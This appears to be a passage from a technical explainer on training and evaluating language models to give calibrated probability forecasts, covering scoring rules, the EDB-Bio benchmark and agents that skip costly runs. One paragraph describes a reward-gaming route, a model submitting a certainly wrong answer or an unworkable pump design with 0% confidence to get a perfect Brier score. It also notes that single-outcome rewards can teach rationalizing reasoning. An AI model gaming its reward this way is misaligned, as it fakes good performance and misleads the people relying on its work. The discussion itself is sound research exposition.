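The last term does not depend on s, and the squared term is zero only when s equals p. A model rewarded for a low Brier score therefore does best by stating p. *AlphaBet* (2026) separates two reasons why a forecast can be poor: the model may lack information, or it may state a probability that its information does not support. Scoring penalizes misreporting but does not provide missing information, such as a measurement that nobody has made.

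Ordinary training for reasoning gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. *SanSi* (2026) points out that if the model chooses an option at random according to its own probabilities, this reward is highest when it puts all the probability on one option. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a simple remedy, subtracting the chosen option's probability from the reward. A model that chooses "works" after giving it a 60% probability would then gain 0.4 if right and lose 0.6 if wrong. On average, this moves the model's probabilities in the direction that lowers the Brier score.

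Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, rewarded correctness and calibration together. Their model wrote an answer and a confidence, s, and received:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − Brier score

If a model states probability s for an answer whose true probability of being right is p, its expected reward is p² − (s − p)². The model maximizes this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability. The maximum expected reward is 0.64 for an answer with an 80% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

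Without the point for correctness, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. An agent that designs a pump and forecasts its success could do the same by submitting a pump that can't work. Replacing the Brier score with the log score brings this problem back, even with the point for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. Models that only forecast other people's designs don't have this problem because they can't influence the results.

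Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked information it needed.

| Training | Familiar kind of question: accuracy / calibration error | Six other question sets: accuracy / calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% / 0.53 | 53% / 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63% / 0.37 | 54% / 0.46 |
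| Reward for correctness, with a second model to state confidence | 63% / 0.07 | 54% / 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62% / 0.03 | 56% / 0.21 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, but the calibration error of 0.21 on the other question sets is still large. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the model trained only for correctness to write about its uncertainty lowered its error from 0.37 to just 0.34.

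Later work extends the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states about its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to give several possible answers with probabilities.

The choice of scoring rule can matter even among proper rules. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, such as whether US inflation would reach 4% in a given month. The model made eight forecasts for each question, and training made those with above-average scores more likely. If the event happened, training favored the highest forecasts most, even if the true chance had been only 70%, so the model can learn the right probability only from many questions. Xu et al. warn that rewarding a forecast on a single outcome can also teach a model to write reasoning that rationalizes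 that outcome.

On 965 new questions, training with the Brier score cut the calibration error from 0.110 to 0.057, and training with the log score cut it to 0.043. AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.725 to 0.751 with the Brier score and 0.741 with the log score. Training with a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50% cut the calibration error only to 0.095. Only 28.5% of the events happened, so many forecasts should have been well below 50%, where that rule gives little incentive to be accurate. For the same reason, it could be a poor choice for training a model to predict whether designs will work when most fail. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so small differences between the rules could be due to chance.

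### EDB-Bio: forecasts from experimental evidence

The most detailed test of these methods on scientific forecasts is EDB-Bio, which Igoe and colleagues published in October 2026. Its 96,000 training hypotheses and 6,000 test hypotheses come from real data in three fields:

- **Drug effects:** a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells.
- **Gene dependency:** a line of cancer cells needs a particular gene in order to grow.
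- **Human genetics:** a genetic variant shifts a trait in a stated direction.

A model reads up to 16 results related to a hypothesis and states the probability that a withheld experiment supports it. One hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in SNU-1 cells. In one related result, the drug lowered the gene's activity in a lung cell line, and in another it raised the activity by a similar amount in a skin cell line. The withheld experiment supported the hypothesis.

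The researchers balanced the hypotheses so that half in each field were true, which means always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. They trained several versions of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they call Ibis0. They trained one version to write a probability, using a reward based on the Brier score. They trained another, the classifier, to compute a probability directly, using the log score.

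| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC | After Platt scaling: Brier score / calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 | 0.206 / 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 | 0.200 / 0.031 |
| Qwen3, untrained, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.704 | 0.215 / 0.028 |
| Ibis0, written probability, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 | 0.192 / 0.017 |
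| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 | 0.171 / 0.021 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses usefully, but their probabilities were so low that both scored worse than always answering 50%. Platt scaling removed most of this disadvantage. It was fitted on half of the test hypotheses in each field and applied to the other half, so it needed about 1,000 known results per field. Training also improved the ranking, so the classifier kept its lead after every model was recalibrated. Reasoning before answering did not help the trained models. The Ibis0 version that reasons had a Brier score of 0.207, slightly worse than the 0.193 of the version that answers at once.

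The frontier models' low probabilities may partly reflect the test's artificial base rate. Fewer than 10% of measurements are positive in the source data on drug effects and gene dependency, so a model that applied that rate would give low probabilities in both fields. Opus 5's calibration errors there were 0.33 and 0.31, compared with 0.08 in genetics, where the data come from a catalogue made up mostly of significant findings. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

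### A low probability is not low confidence

Igoe and colleagues call these low probabilities "underconfidence", but a model that gives a hypothesis a 5% chance is 95% confident that it is false. An unsure model would give probabilities near 50%.

Overconfident verdicts and pessimism about the hypotheses need different corrections. If a model's verdicts are overconfident in both directions, temperature scaling can pull its probabilities toward 50%. If a model underestimates every hypothesis, all its probabilities should rise, including those above 50%. Multiplying the odds by 4, for example, turns 10% into 31% and 60% into 86%. An engineer told only that a model is "underconfident" might make its probabilities more extreme, which would lower a 10% forecast that should have been raised.

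### What carried over to a new field

The researchers also trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third. It kept 58% to 86% of the calibration improvement from training on all three fields, as measured by the reliability part of the Brier score. It kept almost none of the improvement in resolution, the part that measures how well its predictions separate true hypotheses from false ones. Its Brier score was clearly better than 0.25 in only one of the three fields.

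The classifier apparently learned the right overall level for its probabilities, but not how to rank hypotheses in a field it had not trained on. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that it may have got the level right because half the hypotheses in every field of the test are true. A model that learned this rate from two fields would start at the right level in the third. The same model could be badly calibrated for a workshop where one design in ten works.

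### Overreaction to evidence

A model's probabilities can have the right average but move too far after each new result. Suppose a result moves a model from 50% to 80%, which multiplies its odds by 4. Igoe and colleagues compared such changes with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true, and summarized the relationship with a slope, β:

justified change in odds = (model's change in odds)^β

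If the slope β is 1, the model changed its probability by the right amount. If β is 0.5, a model that moved from 50% to 80% should have moved only to 67%, doubling the odds instead of quadrupling them. Every model had a slope below 1. Untrained Qwen3 answering without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so a move from 50% to 80% should have ended at about 54%. The Ibis0 version that writes a probability without reasoning had a slope of 0.89. The classifier had the best Brier score but a slope of only 0.41.

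Some of the apparent overreaction is noise, because a model that writes its probabilities can give slightly different numbers for the same evidence. The classifier always gives the same number, so this noise can't explain its low slope. A model that overreacts could mislead an engineer who updates a forecast after every trial, since one good run might make a weak design look ready to build.

### Choosing the most informative experiment

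Igoe and colleagues also used the probabilities to decide which of 16 hidden results to reveal. They measured uncertainty in bits. A hypothesis with a probability of 50% has 1 bit of uncertainty, and one at 80% or 20% has 0.72 bits. Suppose a hypothesis is at 50%, and each of two possible experiments is equally likely to support it or count against it. The first would move the probability to 80% or 20%, reducing uncertainty by 0.28 bits. The second would move it only to 60% or 40%, reducing uncertainty by 0.03 bits, so the first is the better choice.

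To estimate this gain for real experiments, the researchers trained another model to write a plausible supporting result and a plausible unsupportive one for each experiment. The classifier estimated how likely each result was and the revised probability after it. The first experiment chosen this way reduced uncertainty by an average of 0.155 bits, about 2.5 times the 0.062 bits achieved by the best model that simply named an experiment. Random choice reduced uncertainty by 0.023 bits.

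When asked to name an experiment directly, Ibis0 chose no better than the other models, so calibration did not help by itself. The 2.5-fold figure may also overstate the method's gain, since the classifier that guided the choices also measured it. The method was only slightly ahead of Opus 5 when measured by the probability given to the correct conclusion. For drug effects, its information gain was similar to the best frontier model's.

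### When a test is worth its cost

EDB-Bio treats all experiments as equally costly, but real tests vary in cost and in what a success is worth. Suppose a test costs C and shows whether a design works. A working design brings a benefit B, and a failed one brings nothing. If the chance of success is p, testing gains pB − C on average and not testing gains 0. The test is therefore worthwhile if:

pB > C, or p > C/B

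If a pump test costs $30,000 and a working pump is worth $100,000, the laboratory should test any pump with more than a 30% chance of working. Imagine that it has 100 pump designs, of which 20 have a 60% chance each and 80 have a 10% chance each. The table shows the expected results if a model's forecasts are correct, 25 percentage points too high, or 35 points too low:

| Forecasts for the two groups | Tests | Working pumps found | Cost of tests | Benefit | Net result |
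|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 10% (correct) | 20 | 12 | $0.6 million | $1.2 million | +$0.6 million |
| 85% and 35% (too high) | 100 | 20 | $3.0 million | $2.0 million | −$1.0 million |
| 25% and 0% (too low) | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Overestimating the weak designs adds 80 tests, which cost $2.4 million and find pumps worth only $0.8 million. Underestimating the strong designs loses $0.6 million in profit. Errors that don't move a design across the threshold cause no loss. If the forecasts for the strong group were only 25 points too low, at 35%, the laboratory would still test the right 20 pumps.

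If the laboratory can run only 20 tests, ranking matters more than calibration when choosing which pumps to test, because all three sets of forecasts rank the same 20 pumps first. Before an expensive test, the laboratory can also use a cheaper check, such as asking a model only whether the design is physically possible.

If a laboratory tests only designs with high forecasts, it never learns whether the ones it rejected would have worked, which makes it hard to recalibrate low forecasts. Testing a small random sample of rejected designs would provide the missing data.

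### Agents that skip some of the runs

Agents that write machine learning programs often have to wait hours for a result, so several systems use forecasts to avoid some of the runs. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) presents ForeAgent, which uses forecasts to choose which program to run. The paper first tests two models on 18,438 pairs of programs. DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning, picked the better program 61.5% of the time, and GPT-5.1 picked it 58.8% of the time. Even running both programs on validation data identified the one that did better on the hidden test data only 72.2% of the time.

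DeepSeek's prediction accuracy rose from 56.7% with the code alone to 61.3% when it was also given a checked report on the data, which might include a note that one category is rare. An engineer who asks about a pump may similarly get a better forecast by describing the water and the load as well as the pump.

ForeAgent writes ten candidate programs, uses forecasts to compare them in pairs with a confidence threshold of 0.7, and runs only the winner. It then judges that program by its measured score. On five scientific tasks, ForeAgent reached its best performance in about a sixth of the time taken by AIDE, the agent it is based on, which runs every program it writes. ForeAgent also explored 3.2 times as many programs, and its final score, the share of human competitors it beat, was 6% higher.

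Such weak forecasts can be useful because they take seconds. When the model ranked short lists of programs, its ranking had a correlation of about 0.22 with the true one. Under a simple bell-curve assumption, the program the model ranked first out of ten would be about 0.34 standard deviations better than average, while the true best would be 1.54 better. ForeAgent therefore gains only a little from each ranking.

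### Trusting a forecast in place of a run

An agent can also treat a forecast as if it were the result. Let q be its confidence in the forecast, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, and C the cost of running the program. The run is worthwhile if (1 − q)L > C, which means:

q < 1 − C/L

If a wrong forecast wastes 100 minutes of later work, a program that would crash within a minute is worth running unless the agent is more than 99% confident in its forecast. A program that would train for 50 minutes is worth running only if the agent is less than 50% confident.

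Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, applied a similar idea. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the logs of 497,056 programs to predict what a new program would print, including error messages and scores. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model without this training. Its confidence is the probability it gives to the most likely outcome, either a clean run or a particular type of error. The agent then follows these rules:

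- It trusts a predicted clean run if confidence is at least 50%.
- It trusts a predicted error only if confidence is at least 56% or 83%, depending on the search method.
- It always runs a program with the best predicted score so far, because only a measured score can decide what it submits.
- It never runs a program that it expects to exceed the time limit.

The researchers tested five search methods on 17 tasks, with three 12-hour sessions per task. Skipping runs based on confidence scores reduced the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40%. The average result improved for four methods and fell slightly for the fifth, but most of these differences were small compared with their uncertainty. In a separate comparison, using confidence to choose which runs to skip took 19% less running time than skipping them at random, with similar final results, so the scores contained useful information.

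Ko and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying several values in shorter sessions. An agent tuned this way can work well even if the model's 83% predictions do not come true 83% of the time, because the tuning finds a useful threshold on whatever scale the model uses. But the threshold may stop working when the tasks change. All 17 tasks also appeared in the training data. On three other tasks that did not, the accuracy of the predicted output was 53.3%. An engineer could not easily copy the method for pumps, since few manufacturers have even a thousandth as many logged tests.

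Low confidence can also be a reason to test a design. One of the five methods adds a bonus for uncertainty to a program's predicted score, so that the agent sometimes runs a program it may have underestimated. In a separate comparison, the agent with the bonus beat an average of 45.4% of leaderboard competitors, compared with 38.6% without it.

### Handing decisions to someone else

In *Decision-Centric Research*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a small model that makes individual choices for a scientific agent, such as whether the evidence is sufficient, what to do next, and when to stop. If the small model's confidence in a choice falls below a threshold, the agent passes the decision to a stronger model or a person. In this proposal, an action's value is its expected progress minus its cost, which has the same form as pB − C.

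The researchers tested the choices but not the whole system, so they did not measure whether it saves experiments. On 500 test cases, their 0.6-billion-parameter model made the correct choice 89.4% of the time, compared with 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. However, programmed rules determined which choices counted as correct. The small model had learned these rules from examples, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had not seen them. On 60 cases from an earlier version, an independent model agreed with the rules 25% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The high score therefore shows that the small model learned the rules, but not that following them leads to better research.

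The model can also return a short list of options for a person to check, instead of a single choice. Zeng and colleagues set a probability cut-off for each kind of decision, aiming to include the correct option 95% of the time. The lists averaged 1.5 options and contained the correct one in 97.1% of cases. But each cut-off came from only 20 to 29 reserved cases. With so few, the formula sets the cut-off at the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option, so a single unusual case can make every list longer.
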